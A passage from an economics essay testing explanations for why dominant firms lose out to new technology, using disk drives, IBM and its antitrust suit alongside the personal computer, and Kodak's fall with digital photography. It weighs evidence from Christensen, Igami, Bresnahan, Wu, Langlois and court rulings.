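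A disruptive product must also improve quickly to threaten the incumbent. The capacity of 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50 percent a year, while the capacity desktop users needed grew by about 25 percent. The small drives were soon good enough for minicomputers too, and their makers began competing for the older firms' customers.

Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch disk drives, shows how a competent company can miss the next technology. Its engineers had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985, and its marketing staff showed them to existing customers such as IBM, who wanted drives of 40 to 60 megabytes for their next desktop machines. The prototype held 20 megabytes and cost more per megabyte, so Seagate's executives cancelled it. Two years later Conner Peripherals, a spinoff founded by people from the industry, began selling 3.5-inch drives for portable computers and small desktops,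 and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate was right about what its existing customers wanted, but the first large market for the drive came from other buyers.

A theory of why dominant firms fail is more useful if it also explains why newcomers sometimes lose. In 1989 an entrant, Prairietek, released a 2.5-inch disk drive and captured nearly the whole market, then worth $30 million. Conner released its own the next year and held 95 percent of the market by the end of 1990. Prairietek went bankrupt in 1991. The computer makers who already bought Conner's drives wanted the smaller size for their notebooks, so for Conner it was a sustaining change.

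Christensen's next prediction was wrong. In 1995 entrants had 98 percent of the market for 1.8-inch drives, whose largest early use was in portable heart monitors. He and Joseph Bower had warned that companies which stuck to 2.5-inch drives would lose out to new competitors, and they told a Conner executive who disagreed that he was making the mistake they described. By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives, and the larger sizes dominated the industry.

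Most entrants did no better than the incumbents. Of 129 firms that entered the industry after 1976, 109 had failed by 1995. Most of the survivors were newcomers, partly because so many newcomers had entered.

### Testing the explanations on disk drives

Christensen thought that fear of cannibalization was overrated as an explanation, because a new disk drive often sold to new customers at first. The economist Mitsuru Igami tested this on the same industry. A 2013 draft of Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* uses data from an annual trade directory that tracked 178 manufacturers for more than two decades. Across four changes of drive size, only about half the incumbents ever adopted the new size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

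Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He first estimated how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes, which determines how much a firm's new drive would reduce sales of its old one. He then estimated production costs and profits for different numbers of competitors, and inferred the cost of innovating from when firms actually innovated. Finally, he simulated the industry again with firms that ignored one incentive at a time, such as the loss of old sales or the chance to pre-empt a rival.

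The published version, Igami (2017), attributes at least 57 percent of the innovation gap between incumbents and entrants to cannibalization. Incumbents held back even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals and could innovate at substantially lower cost than entrants. This is the best quantitative evidence that the replacement effect can outweigh an incumbent's advantages, and it suggests that some apparent organizational inertia is a sensible reluctance to undercut a profitable product.

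The 57 percent figure depends on a model in which firms foresee, on average, how the industry will develop. Seagate's executives don't seem to have done that when they cancelled the 3.5-inch drive, and it is hard to use such a model to distinguish a bad forecast from a high cost or a weak incentive. The industry was also fairly competitive, with no monopolist. A monopolist would have more profit to protect, which strengthens both the replacement effect and the motive for pre-emption, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to one.

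### Checking Christensen's cases with experts

Disk drives were an unusual industry, as Christensen stressed, so the theory's reach depends on his other examples. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined all 77 cases from his first two books on the subject. They surveyed and interviewed about 80 experts, at least one for each case, and didn't mention disruption until the end of the conversation. King later wrote in EIX, an online publication on entrepreneurship, that most of the experts were academics and that using Christensen's own examples should have favored the theory.

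The experts looked for four elements. In 53 of the 77 cases, the incumbents had been steadily improving their products. Only 17 cases involved incumbents whose products had gone beyond what customers needed, the condition that is supposed to give a simpler product its opening. In 47, the incumbents could have responded effectively but failed to, and in 48 they floundered because of the new competitor. All four elements were present in just seven cases, or 9 percent.

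That headline number comes from a stricter test than necessary. As Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) remarked, the test applies the theory very literally, and at most 17 cases could have passed once the experts had rejected the second element in the other 60. Christensen and colleagues (2018) argued that the theory's core concepts were still widely misunderstood. Konno (2026) later examined 149 documents on the theory, found important issues still unresolved, and offered another definition.

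The separate counts matter more to the skeptic's third premise than the 9 percent does. In 29 cases the incumbent did not flounder, even though Christensen had chosen the cases as examples of disruption. Some incumbents found the new product useful in their own business, and others stayed in business alongside it. In 30 cases the experts thought the incumbent could never have responded effectively. A sawmill company, for instance, had no particular skills for competing with plastics.

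King and Baatartogtokh also found simpler reasons for incumbents to lose. In at least 40 percent of the cases, a change in business conditions had increased the advantage of large operations. Railroads, for example, allowed a few big meatpacking plants to supply much of the country, and local slaughterhouses closed. In at least 30 percent, a new opportunity had attracted so many firms that they outnumbered the incumbents. An incumbent can lose in this situation without making a mistake. If one incumbent and nine entrants have equal chances of finding the best business model, an entrant will find it nine times out of ten.

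### One reputation for two businesses

Christensen's account suggests that a dominant firm could solve the problem by setting up a separate company inside the old one, with its own staff and customers. Bresnahan and colleagues explain why this may not be enough. They studied IBM's response to the personal computer and Microsoft's response to the internet, and concluded that both firms were very well managed. Both saw the new technology's importance soon enough, had the skills for it and invested heavily through separate units, but later folded those units back into the main organization.

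Bresnahan and colleagues model two markets, one established and one new, whose customers value different things. A firm can normally choose whether to use an asset in both. Coca-Cola puts one brand on many drinks because a single reputation suits them all, while General Electric used almost entirely different assets to make locomotives and to sell financial services. But the firm has no such choice with what they call necessarily shared assets, which belong to the firm as a whole. A credit rating is one example. When a small unit of the insurer AIG got into trouble in the financial crisis, AIG's other, healthy divisions couldn't borrow either. A firm's reputation is also necessarily shared if the two markets are close enough that customers in one hear about the other.

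Suppose customers in the old market want a supplier that consults them and tests everything, and customers in the new one want a supplier that moves fast. A firm with a reputation for care would earn 100 in the old market and 20 in the new one. A firm with a reputation for speed would earn 60 and 50. Two independent firms could each have the reputation that suited their market and earn 150 between them. A single firm in both markets must pick one reputation, and it will rightly choose care, which earns 120 in total against 110 for speed. Its new division will then earn 20 in a market where an independent rival earns 50. This shortfall of 30 is a diseconomy of scope, an extra cost of running both businesses in one firm.

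If the old market later shrinks by half, the totals become 70 and 80, and the firm should switch. By then the newcomers may have been building the right reputation for years.

Giving the new division its own building and budget changes none of these figures, because customers still know who owns it. For example, IBM's mainframe customers came to treat faults in its personal computers as a sign of trouble throughout IBM. Separating the reputations would require a sale or spinoff.

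The shared asset also creates conflict between managers. Each division wants the reputation that suits its own customers, and senior managers can't write a contract that fully resolves the conflict. If they pay division heads for their own division's results, the heads will fight over the asset, but if they pay them for the whole firm's results, each has less reason to work hard at running his or her division. The conflict gets worse as the new business succeeds, though Bresnahan and colleagues point out that it often isn't visible at the start, when the business is small and nobody yet knows what its customers will value.

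Diseconomies of scope differ from the replacement effect, although they often occur together. In the example, the new business takes no sales from the old one, and the cost comes entirely from the shared reputation. Microsoft faced both problems. Managers of its Windows operating system worried that a browser based on open standards would weaken Windows, so outside developers had good reason to doubt any promise of openness from the browser team. Microsoft won the browser market anyway, but Bresnahan and colleagues argue that it gave up profitable opportunities elsewhere on the internet by using the browser to protect Windows.

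The explanation fits two important cases closely, but they can't show how common such assets are. Bresnahan and colleagues suspect the assets are fairly common but say they have no general theory of when an asset must be shared. Their account has an advantage over explanations that rely on complacent managers, because it can explain why an incumbent loses even when its managers act sensibly.

### When the incumbent survives

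Each explanation implies conditions under which the incumbent should manage the change of technology.

| Explanation | The incumbent is likely to survive if |
| --- | --- |
| Replacement effect | competition has already reduced its old profit, or the new product sells alongside the old one |
| Pre-emption | the old product can still compete, and the incumbent can reliably secure every important way into the market |
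| Knowledge built into the organization | the new technology replaces a component but leaves the architecture alone, as when telephones went from analog to digital dialing |
| Disruption | its existing customers want the new product from the start, as Conner's did |
| Diseconomies of scope | one reputation suits both markets, or the markets are far enough apart for the firm to have two |

Incumbents meet these conditions often enough that "usually fail" is too strong as a general rule. About half the established disk-drive makers adopted the next size of drive, in an industry that Christensen chose to study for its turmoil. The claim is much safer for a technology that makes the old product worthless and sells first to people the incumbent doesn't serve. Even then, timing matters, and *Disruptive Timing* shows with a model that an entrant can sometimes delay or prevent the incumbent's response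 by choosing when to enter.

An incumbent that meets none of the conditions can still try to buy a company that has the new technology. Disney worked with Pixar on computer animation and later acquired it. A purchase brings in a team that already knows how to make the new product and has customers for it, which deals with Henderson and Clark's problem and much of Christensen's. It doesn't remove a conflict over reputation, since the two businesses now have the same owner. But it can preserve a monopoly, and the newcomer's shareholders will often be glad to sell. Merger law determines whether they may, so the third premise is partly about law, which the skeptic treats as unimportant in the sixth premise.

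## IBM and the personal computer: how much was technology and how much was law

IBM's loss of control over computing is the skeptics' favorite example. But it doesn't cleanly test their sixth premise, that law contributes little, because the federal government was trying to break IBM up for most of the years when the personal computer was developing. The government dropped its suit before any ruling, so any effect the suit had came from IBM's managers behaving differently while it was pending.

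### IBM in court

In 1971 IBM had about 259,000 employees and revenue of $7.2 billion. It dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers that served a whole company or government agency. Its cheapest computers cost over $100,000. Its main line since 1964 had been the System/360, a family of compatible machines that let a growing customer move to a bigger computer and keep its software.

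The Justice Department sued IBM on January 17, 1969, the last business day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. The department estimated that IBM took about 70 percent of the yearly revenue from general-purpose computers. It accused IBM of protecting this position by including software in the price of its hardware, selling unprofitable "fighting machines" to intimidate competitors, and announcing products it had reason to think it couldn't deliver on time. The department asked the court to break up the company.

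Pretrial work took more than six years and the trial took another six, from May 1975 to June 1981. IBM called 856 witnesses. Robert Bork, a law professor at Yale, described the case as the "antitrust division's Vietnam". On January 8, 1982, the Justice Department dropped it as "without merit", as Feder (1982) reported in *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*.

IBM had lost ground by then. Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, quotes an estimate that its market share fell from about 50 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1982. The estimate probably covers a broader market than the Justice Department's 70 percent figure, because it starts so much lower. Personal computers explain little of the fall, because few companies had bought any yet. The growing challenge Feder described came from Japanese computer makers and American companies whose equipment worked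 with IBM's programs, and these rivals used much the same technology as IBM.

### A computer built from other companies' parts

The personal computer came from hobbyists and small firms. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) traces the industry to a kit in 1975 and reports that few of its founders expected office workers to be the main customers. Office workers began buying after outsiders wrote a spreadsheet, VisiCalc, for Apple's machines and a word processor, WordStar, for machines that ran CP/M, an operating system (the basic program that other programs depend on). These new buyers worked for the corporations that already bought IBM's mainframes.

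IBM had a group in Boca Raton, Florida, that followed small computers. Its head, William Lowe, persuaded senior management in 1980 to let the group build one. IBM's managers could normally take an objection to any project to a central committee, which slowed decisions. For this project, the chief executive, Frank Cary, let it be known that anyone who objected would have to travel to headquarters at once and defend the objection. Bresnahan and colleagues report that nobody objected for a year.

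The group had less than a year to produce a design, compared with two or three years by IBM's usual methods, so it bought most of the parts, including the microprocessor from Intel. It sold the machine through Sears and a chain of computer shops, and published technical details so that other firms could make software and add-ons. It wanted CP/M as the operating system, but the system's owner feared giving away secrets to IBM. The group turned to Microsoft, a company with 32 employees, which bought a clone of CP/M for the purpose. The contract left Microsoft free to license the system to other computer makers.

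The PC's main proprietary component was the BIOS, a small program that connects the operating system to the hardware. IBM expected its copyright in the BIOS to stop anyone from making an exact copy of the machine.

The IBM PC went on sale in 1981 and was an immediate success. IBM sold 670,000 in 1983. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion a year and, as a separate firm, would have been the third-largest computer company in the world.

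### Losing control of the standard

Compaq and other firms soon wrote their own versions of the BIOS, using engineers who had never seen IBM's code. With these versions and Microsoft's operating system, they could sell "clones" that ran the same programs as IBM's machines. By 1986 more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold came from companies other than IBM.

IBM also lost sole control over how the machine worked. When customers found IBM's display standard inadequate, the start-up Hercules sold a better one on a plug-in card, and Lotus, the leading spreadsheet maker, quickly supported it. Lotus, Intel and Microsoft jointly introduced a way to add more memory. Bresnahan points out that such suppliers had a strong incentive to help clone makers, because cheaper and better computers meant more customers for chips and software.

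Meanwhile, the PC division was losing its independence. One cause was the conflict over IBM's reputation, which Bresnahan and colleagues treat as a diseconomy of scope. Another was that IBM's sales force earned no commission when a customer bought a PC at Sears. The PCjr, a home model launched in 1983, sold badly and had a keyboard that people ridiculed, which strengthened the case of the division's critics. That year the division stopped reporting directly to the chief executive. In January 1985 it lost control of sales to dealers, and in June IBM moved two hundred of its top executives from Florida to an office near headquarters.

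New PC models now needed the agreement of the rest of IBM. In April 1987 IBM announced the PS/2, whose proprietary slots did not accept existing add-on cards. Managers of IBM's large systems valued the new design because it would help PCs retrieve data from mainframes, but few PC buyers wanted that yet. IBM also withdrew its best-selling PC from the American market to push customers toward the PS/2. In 1988 nine clone makers responded with a rival design that still accepted the old cards, and buyers preferred it.

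Bresnahan and colleagues conclude that IBM's loss of technical leadership became inevitable once its PC division lost its independence, although they say it would be extremely difficult to work out what would have happened otherwise. Their explanation, which doesn't involve antitrust, is that IBM tried to make the standard its own before it had the power to do so, in order to suit its mainframe business.

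### Selling software separately

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who later advised President Biden on competition policy, thinks this kind of history leaves out the lawsuit. In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020), he argues that a firm on trial for monopolization will avoid anything that might strengthen the case against it, and that IBM's caution left room for newcomers. The evidence for the several steps in this argument varies greatly in quality.

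The best-supported link is IBM's decision in 1968 to sell software separately. Until then, the price of leasing a mainframe included programs and programmers' time, so independent software firms had to compete with products that seemed free. As the Justice Department prepared its suit, IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, warned that bundling was a "glaring violation of antitrust law" and that IBM would lose if it had to defend the practice. Thomas Watson Jr., the chief executive, who described this advice in his memoir, decided to unbundle late in 1968, hoping to head off the suit. In June 1969 IBM offered seventeen programs separately.

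A memoir by the person who made the decision is unusually good evidence. It goes against the 1983 account by Franklin Fisher, James McKie and Richard Mancke, who argued that IBM mainly wanted to cut the cost of supporting its customers. Fisher, an MIT economist, had been IBM's leading expert witness.

In *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, the economist Richard Langlois (2024) accepts that the threat of a suit played a part in IBM's decision to unbundle, or charge separately for software, but thinks IBM would have done so anyway for commercial reasons. Other firms had begun to sell disk drives and larger subsystems that worked with the System/360. As long as software came free with the hardware, IBM had no good way to charge customers who used it on a competitor's equipment. Watts Humphrey, a senior engineer involved in the decision, recalled that management wanted to unbundle "for competitive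 reasons as well as to prevent an antitrust suit".

Wu's and Langlois's accounts are compatible, and closer than their titles suggest. Wu says that the antitrust case sped up IBM's unbundling but admits that it might have happened anyway. Langlois says that the antitrust threat may have sped it up. They disagree about how long IBM would have waited without legal pressure, and neither has evidence that could settle the question.

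Unbundling is limited evidence of the lawsuit's effect, because IBM announced the change in December 1968, before the government had filed the suit. IBM unbundled because of the threat of a suit and a 1956 settlement, which Humphrey called the "initial trigger". The lawsuit itself can only have stopped IBM from bundling its software again. Unbundling also weakened IBM slowly. IBM was the largest supplier of software and services through the 1970s and 1980s, although it never controlled that business as it did mainframes. In 1987 American sales of packaged software were still only $5.9 billion, compared with $14.2 billion for programming services.

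### The contract with Microsoft

The evidence about the operating system is much weaker. Wu concedes that IBM bought in parts mainly to save time, but an exclusive license would have been just as quick to sign, and IBM was by far the stronger party. Wu relies on Joseph Porac, who studied the deal and listed "antitrust phobia" as one of IBM's two main reasons for leaving Microsoft so much freedom. Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris wrote in a 1993 book that IBM was wary of owning operating system software because software writers might sue.

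Porac's other reason was that IBM had had bad experiences developing operating systems and didn't want to manage the code. Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, gave a third reason in a 1994 interview that Stapp quotes. Microsoft accepted a low fixed fee with no royalty, but insisted that only it could license the system to other computer makers. Gates expected clones and planned to make his money from them. He was not a neutral source on his own deal, but the bargain makes sense even without any fear of antitrust, particularly if IBM thought the BIOS would keep the clones out.

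IBM's offer to buy CP/M outright, which Wu himself reports, is also hard to reconcile with the antitrust explanation. If IBM's lawyers were afraid of owning an operating system, they should have stopped that offer too. IBM then turned down a chance to buy Microsoft's system in 1980, during the same trial, so something other than the trial must account for the difference.

Langlois argues that the PC emerged "at precisely the time when IBM was savoring victory" over the government. That timing fits the PC's launch better than IBM's contract with Microsoft. IBM first called Microsoft in July 1980, in the sixth year of the trial. Feder reports that IBM had estimated the trial might run into 1984, and talks to narrow the case broke down in October 1980. The official who eventually dropped the suit agreed to review it only in June 1981. IBM had been winning private antitrust suits, so its lawyers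 may have been confident, but in 1980 they still had to worry about a breakup. Antitrust may well have made IBM's negotiators less demanding, but the evidence doesn't show that it decided the terms.

### Lawyers and the companies IBM didn't buy

The suit changed daily life at IBM. Paul Carroll, a reporter who covered the company, wrote that lawyers decided what people could say at meetings. Executives could not discuss market share or analyze competitors, and developers could not buy a competitor's machine. Watson wrote that the case "began to color everything we did". Langlois replies that most of Watson's examples were absurd changes in vocabulary, such as a ban on military metaphors.

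The group that mattered most for the PC seems to have escaped at least some of these rules. Bresnahan and colleagues found that the Boca Raton staff knew the workings of every small computer on the market, which would have been difficult without access to any. Wu suggests that the group existed partly because of the suit, since Cary had divided IBM into units that could survive a breakup. Bresnahan and colleagues give a commercial reason for the group's independence. IBM had recently failed with a smaller computer, the 4300, after its mainframe division insisted on design compromises, and management didn't want to repeat the mistake.

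The last link Wu draws between antitrust law and the personal computer is that IBM did not buy the companies that later threatened it. In the 1970s its lawyers discouraged it from acquiring makers of small computers. It considered buying Atari, though Wu says it is unclear whether antitrust was the reason it didn't. In 1986 IBM declined Gates's offer of a tenth of Microsoft. Carroll reports Lowe's explanation that IBM "didn't want to be seen as dominating the PC market too thoroughly".

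That is testimony from a manager who was there, about a decision made four years after the suit ended. Late in 1982, though, within a year of the dismissal, IBM paid $250 million for 12 percent of Intel, which made the PC's most important part. Langlois cites this purchase against Wu. But Intel was in some financial difficulty, so IBM could present the purchase as a rescue, whereas a share in a thriving Microsoft would have looked like an attempt to take control. Fear of antitrust can explain why IBM refused a share in Microsoft, but it clearly didn't stop IBM from buying into a supplier.

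### The argument that technology would have done it anyway

In *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* (2011), Crandall and Jackson studied the cases against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft. A successful case against an oil or steel monopoly leads to more output at lower prices, but they argue that in high technology the benefit has to come from new products. They doubt that officials can design a remedy that leads to products nobody has thought of. Technology Liberation Front's *Did Antitrust Really Make a Difference in Major High Tech Cases* (2011) quotes their conclusion that the major changes in all three markets came from new technology that the litigation apparently did not unleash.

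The argument is strong against the breakup the government sought, but weaker as a verdict on the whole episode. Officials who drew up a complaint in 1969 could not have planned for the microprocessor, and a breakup might have produced several mainframe companies just as mainframes were becoming less important. But Wu reasonably complains that Crandall and Jackson mention unbundling as one of the government's aims without saying that IBM did it.

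Fisher's side of the debate also relied on evidence of market entry. In a private suit, *Telex v. IBM*, he described data processing as a young industry in which changing technology kept creating opportunities for new firms. Reason's *Trustbusting for Fun & Profit* reports his figure that the number of companies leasing out computer equipment grew from 30 in 1966 to 150 in 1969. But those companies depended partly on antitrust law. IBM had only leased its machines until the 1956 settlement required it to sell them as well, on terms comparable to its leases. This allowed leasing companies to buy IBM computers and rent them out.

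IBM's falling market share is ambiguous for a similar reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has cited IBM as a firm that was probably dominant in 1969 but had lost its monopoly power in many markets by the time the government's antitrust case against it ended. Skeptics of antitrust take this as proof that markets correct themselves. But the Cato Institute's *System Error* argues that the suit gave IBM a reason to raise prices and let its share slip, since a large share was evidence against it in court. If so, the suit cost computer buyers money, which is a good argument against bringing it. It would also mean that the law contributed to IBM's decline, so skeptics who accept this argument can't attribute all of the decline to technology.

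### An IBM that was never sued

Wu and his critics imply different histories for an IBM without a lawsuit, or the threat of one.

| | If Wu is right | If his critics are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | IBM keeps bundling it for years, and independent firms stay small | IBM unbundles slightly later to stop rivals using its programs free |
| PC operating system | IBM owns it or has exclusive rights | Microsoft gets much the same contract |
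| Clones | IBM blocks them or buys the suppliers they need | They appear within a few years |
| Control of the PC standard | IBM keeps it | IBM loses it through its own internal conflicts |

Wu has sometimes gone further. In an interview that Stapp reprints, he said that if nobody had been watching IBM, "maybe we'd still be using mainframes". That is very unlikely. Apple and others were selling personal computers before IBM took much notice, so IBM had no need to restrain itself from crushing the industry. Wu finds signs of interest among IBM's managers in the mid-1970s, but Bresnahan and colleagues think the company had no reason to see the PC as a threat or an opportunity before the end of the decade.

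IBM's earlier history helps test the more modest claim. The Justice Department had also sued IBM in 1952 over its leases and punched cards, and the case was pending until a settlement in January 1956. Remington Rand had introduced the first commercial general-purpose electronic computer in 1951, which threatened IBM's punched-card machine business. IBM introduced its own computer in 1953 and retrained its sales force. Scherer (2005), in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*, reports that it was soon much more successful than Remington. The pending lawsuit therefore didn't prevent IBM from taking over the next technology, although a case about leases probably frightened its managers less than a demand for a breakup.

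If the suit had been holding IBM back, IBM should have become bolder after it ended in 1982, and in some ways it did. It bought the Intel shares, and the legal scholar Richard Epstein, whom Stapp quotes, says it cut prices to win back customers. In 1987 it openly tried to take control of the PC standard, with a plan that government lawyers had no part in designing. The attempt failed because customers had other computers to buy.

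Wu can reply that by 1987 it was too late. IBM had signed the contract with Microsoft during the trial, and the contract let clone makers buy the operating system they needed. A restraint of only a few years can have permanent effects if it comes at the right moment. This is a good answer, but it makes the case about the PC depend on the step with the weakest evidence. Even exclusive rights might not have protected IBM for long. Microsoft's system was itself a clone of CP/M, whose owners threatened to sue without success, so another company could probably have cloned Microsoft's.

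The sixth premise holds up fairly well for the personal computer, since IBM's internal conflict and the ease of copying its machine explain most of what happened. It holds up less well for software, where the threat of a suit brought forward, perhaps by several years, a change that helped independent firms.

### The market IBM kept

IBM kept its lead in mainframes throughout the 1980s, which the usual story of its displacement by the personal computer leaves out. At the end of 1984 it was the most valuable company in the world, worth $79 billion. Serious competition for mainframes arrived around 1990, and it came more from larger machines (minicomputers and workstations) than from PCs. IBM still led the mainframe market after that, but the market was worth much less to it.

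IBM lost control of the next market, personal computers. The PC standard passed to Microsoft, which then became dominant itself, and businesses with new tasks for computers could increasingly do them on machines that IBM didn't control. Customers whose essential programs ran only on IBM mainframes gained much less. Forty years after the Justice Department first sued to break up IBM, the American Antitrust Institute (2009) described a new investigation of the company, which seemed to follow complaints that IBM was refusing to license the patents competitors needed to build compatible mainframes.

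## Kodak and digital photography

The skeptic's fourth premise is that outsiders can obtain what they need to enter a dominant firm's market. In photography, very few could do so for most of the twentieth century, but hundreds did after the technology changed. Kodak's case is also a cleaner test of technology's effect than IBM's, because the government ended its last restraints on Kodak's film business in 1995, before digital cameras sold in significant numbers.

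### Why film was hard to make

Color film started as a roll of plastic 60 inches wide. Machines coated it with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each at a precise thickness, while it moved at 300 feet a minute. Workers then cut and packaged it, and every step took place in the dark. A film plant cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Shih (2016), in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, judged that only two competitors, Fujifilm of Japan and Agfa-Gevaert of Europe, had the skill and scale to challenge Kodak seriously. Konica and 3M also sold film in the United States, but no other company made any for amateurs there by the mid-1990s, according to Judge Miner's opinion in *United States v. Eastman Kodak Co* (1995).

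A newcomer could not avoid this expense by making only cameras, because most of the profit was in film. George Eastman, Kodak's founder, cut the price of his cheapest camera from $25 in 1888 to $1 in 1900, expecting each camera to use at least twenty rolls. Shops also benefited from film, because customers came in once to buy it, again to drop it off for developing and a third time to collect the prints.

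### Parts that anyone could buy

A digital camera needs a sensor that turns light into electrical signals and chips that process and store the picture. These parts came from the general-purpose semiconductor industry, which already made huge numbers of chips for computers and communications. Suppliers sold them to any buyer. The parts were also modular, meaning a designer could combine them without knowing much about how each one worked. Shih writes that a good engineer could buy the building blocks and put together a camera.

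The same openness meant that hardly any company could earn a steady profit from digital cameras. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of Kodak's attempts to renew itself, reports that numerous competitors had entered by 1999, when world sales first reached a million cameras a year. Prices fell, and unlike in Aghion and Howitt's model, no new monopolist replaced the old one, which was better for customers.

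### What Kodak's managers knew

Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built the first portable digital camera in 1975, and the company chose not to sell it. Shih, who arrived at Kodak in 1997, says that senior managers were by then constantly tracking how fast digital pictures were replacing film, contrary to the popular story that Kodak ignored its own invention. The managers kept quiet in public because they feared that shops would stop stocking film.

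Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business until 2003, so he is not a neutral witness, but Vinokurova and Kapoor's research supports much of his account. Kodak put 22 researchers to work on electronic sensors in 1972. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986, launched a digital camera for professionals in 1991, and designed and made the QuickTake camera that Apple sold from 1994. In 2004 it led the American market with 21.9 percent of digital camera shipments, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Kodak publicized.

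Two former employees remember the years before Shih's arrival less favorably. Stephen Waybright, who worked on electronic imaging at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, wrote in a comment on Shih's article at MIT Sloan Management Review that the company wanted digital products only where they would not take sales from film. Don Strickland, a former vice-president, told The Independent that he left in 1993 because he couldn't persuade Kodak to make and sell a digital camera. Kodak already sold a professional model by then for $20,000 or more, so Strickland presumably meant one for ordinary buyers.

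These criticisms suggest that the replacement effect slowed Kodak down, but it is much less clear that moving faster would have saved it. Sony's 1981 prototype recorded about 280,000 pixels, when a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of 10 million. Digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002. An earlier start would mostly have meant more years of losses. Kodak did not break even on digital photography until 2003, even though it was one of the leading sellers.

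Kodak's lead in digital cameras was soon worth little. After Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, phones with good cameras made separate cameras unnecessary for most people. They also let people share pictures without printing them. This hurt Kodak's next plan, a line of inkjet printers launched the same year, because Kodak had hoped to profit from ink as it had from film. Craig McGowan, a product manager under Shih, thought the shift away from printing did the most damage, and doubted that Kodak could have beaten Apple even if it had invented the iPhone.

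### The cost of making less film

Kodak's factories made it difficult to profit comfortably from film as the market shrank, because their fixed costs were spread over fewer rolls. Suppose a plant costs $100 million a year to keep open, and each roll needs another $1 of materials. Each roll costs $2 if the plant makes 100 million a year, $3 if it makes 50 million, and $5 if it makes 25 million. If the company raises its price to match, more photographers switch to digital and the cost per roll rises again.

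Kodak's engineers could not simply run the machines more slowly or on narrower rolls. Smaller production lines would have needed new investment, which nobody could justify for a dying product. Film also expires, so Kodak could not stockpile several years' supply. Shih recalls that yearly sales of one film fell below a single production batch. Dropping such a film saved little, because the remaining films then had to cover the plant's fixed costs, and it pushed the photographers who used it toward digital.

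Film prints for cinemas covered much of the factories' overhead for a while. When cinemas converted to digital projection, Kodak couldn't cut costs fast enough. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

### Kodak's decline in figures

| Year | Share of U.S. film sales | Revenue, $ billion | Employees worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | 90% | – | 120,000 (in 1973) |
| 1980 | – | 9.7 | – |
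| 1988 | – | – | 145,300 |
| 1992 | – | about 20 | 132,600 |
| 1994 | 67% | 13.6 | 96,300 |
| 1995 | 70% | 14.9 | 96,600 |
| 2002 | held steady for five years | 12.8 | 70,000 |
| 2012 | – | 7.2 (in 2010) | 18,800 |

The 1976 share comes from The Independent, the 1994 share from Miner's opinion, and the whole 1995 row from the Institute for International Economics. The 1973 employment figure comes from The Week's *The rise and fall of Kodak*, the 1992 employment figure from the company profile *Eastman Kodak Company*, and the 1988 and 2012 employment figures from the Associated Press (2012). The other figures are Kodak's own.

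Kodak's revenue fell most steeply between 1992 and 1994, almost entirely because it disposed of businesses unrelated to cameras. It spun off its chemical business to shareholders at the end of 1993 and sold most of its health businesses in 1994. Sales by the businesses it kept rose from $13.0 billion to $13.6 billion over those two years, according to Kodak's *Form 10-K* for 1994. Using total revenue to date the damage from digital photography therefore places its start about ten years too early.

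### What the decrees did

Kodak had faced antitrust action for much longer than IBM. In 1915 a federal court found that it had monopolized amateur cameras, film and photofinishing (developing and printing) by buying rivals and excluding others. In 1921 Kodak accepted a consent decree (a court order agreed between the parties) that required it to sell many of the companies it had bought. The decree also barred it from exclusive contracts with dealers and from making "private label" film, which shops sell under their own brands.

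In the early 1950s Kodak still sold about 90 percent of American color film. The price of each roll included processing by Kodak, so the company also had about 90 percent of color photofinishing. A second decree, in 1954, made Kodak offer its processing technology to competitors and stop tying film sales to processing. The decree greatly reduced Kodak's share of photofinishing, which was only about 30 percent by the mid-1990s, even after the company had bought its way back into the business during the previous ten years.

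The film market itself stayed concentrated. In *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Co* (1978), a private suit by a photofinisher that also made cameras, the trial court found that Kodak's film share had consistently exceeded 80 percent. It also found that Kodak had used this power to gain ground in cameras by launching a film format that only its own cameras could use at first. An appeals court ruled the next year that Kodak had no duty to warn competitors about new products, according to the Justice Department's *Kodak And Section 2 Of The Sherman Act Timeline*.

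Kodak asked a court to end both antitrust decrees against it in 1993. Judge Michael Telesca agreed in *United States of America v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1994), finding that Kodak no longer had market power in film, and an appeals court upheld his decision in August 1995. The outcome depended heavily on whether the market was American or worldwide. Kodak had 67 percent of American film sales by volume and 75 percent by value, but only 36 percent of world sales, against Fuji's 34 percent. The judges treated the market as worldwide because foreign makers had spare capacity and could quickly ship more film to the United States if Kodak raised its prices.

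The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same estimate. Kodak's economist, Jerry Hausman, calculated that a price rise of 5 percent would cost it 10 percent of its sales, which suggests that customers had good alternatives. The government replied with a standard formula. For a firm that sets its price to maximize profit,

(price − cost of one more unit) / price = 1 / elasticity,

where elasticity is the percentage of sales lost for each 1 percent rise in price. Kodak's elasticity was 2, so its price was twice the cost of making one more roll. The government added that any monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so their readiness to leave is no proof of competition.

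Miner answered that the gap between price and cost also had to pay for research and factories. He also noted that Kodak film cost less than 1 percent more than Fuji's at large discount stores and about 4.5 percent more in smaller shops, though experts considered both excellent. This is decent evidence that Kodak could not charge much more than Fuji, but weaker evidence that either firm charged a competitive price, because two big sellers can both be expensive. Miner acknowledged that another judge might have weighed the evidence differently. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Longstanding Restraints Against Kodak* reported that the government decided in November 1995 not to appeal further.

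### What Fuji took and what digital took

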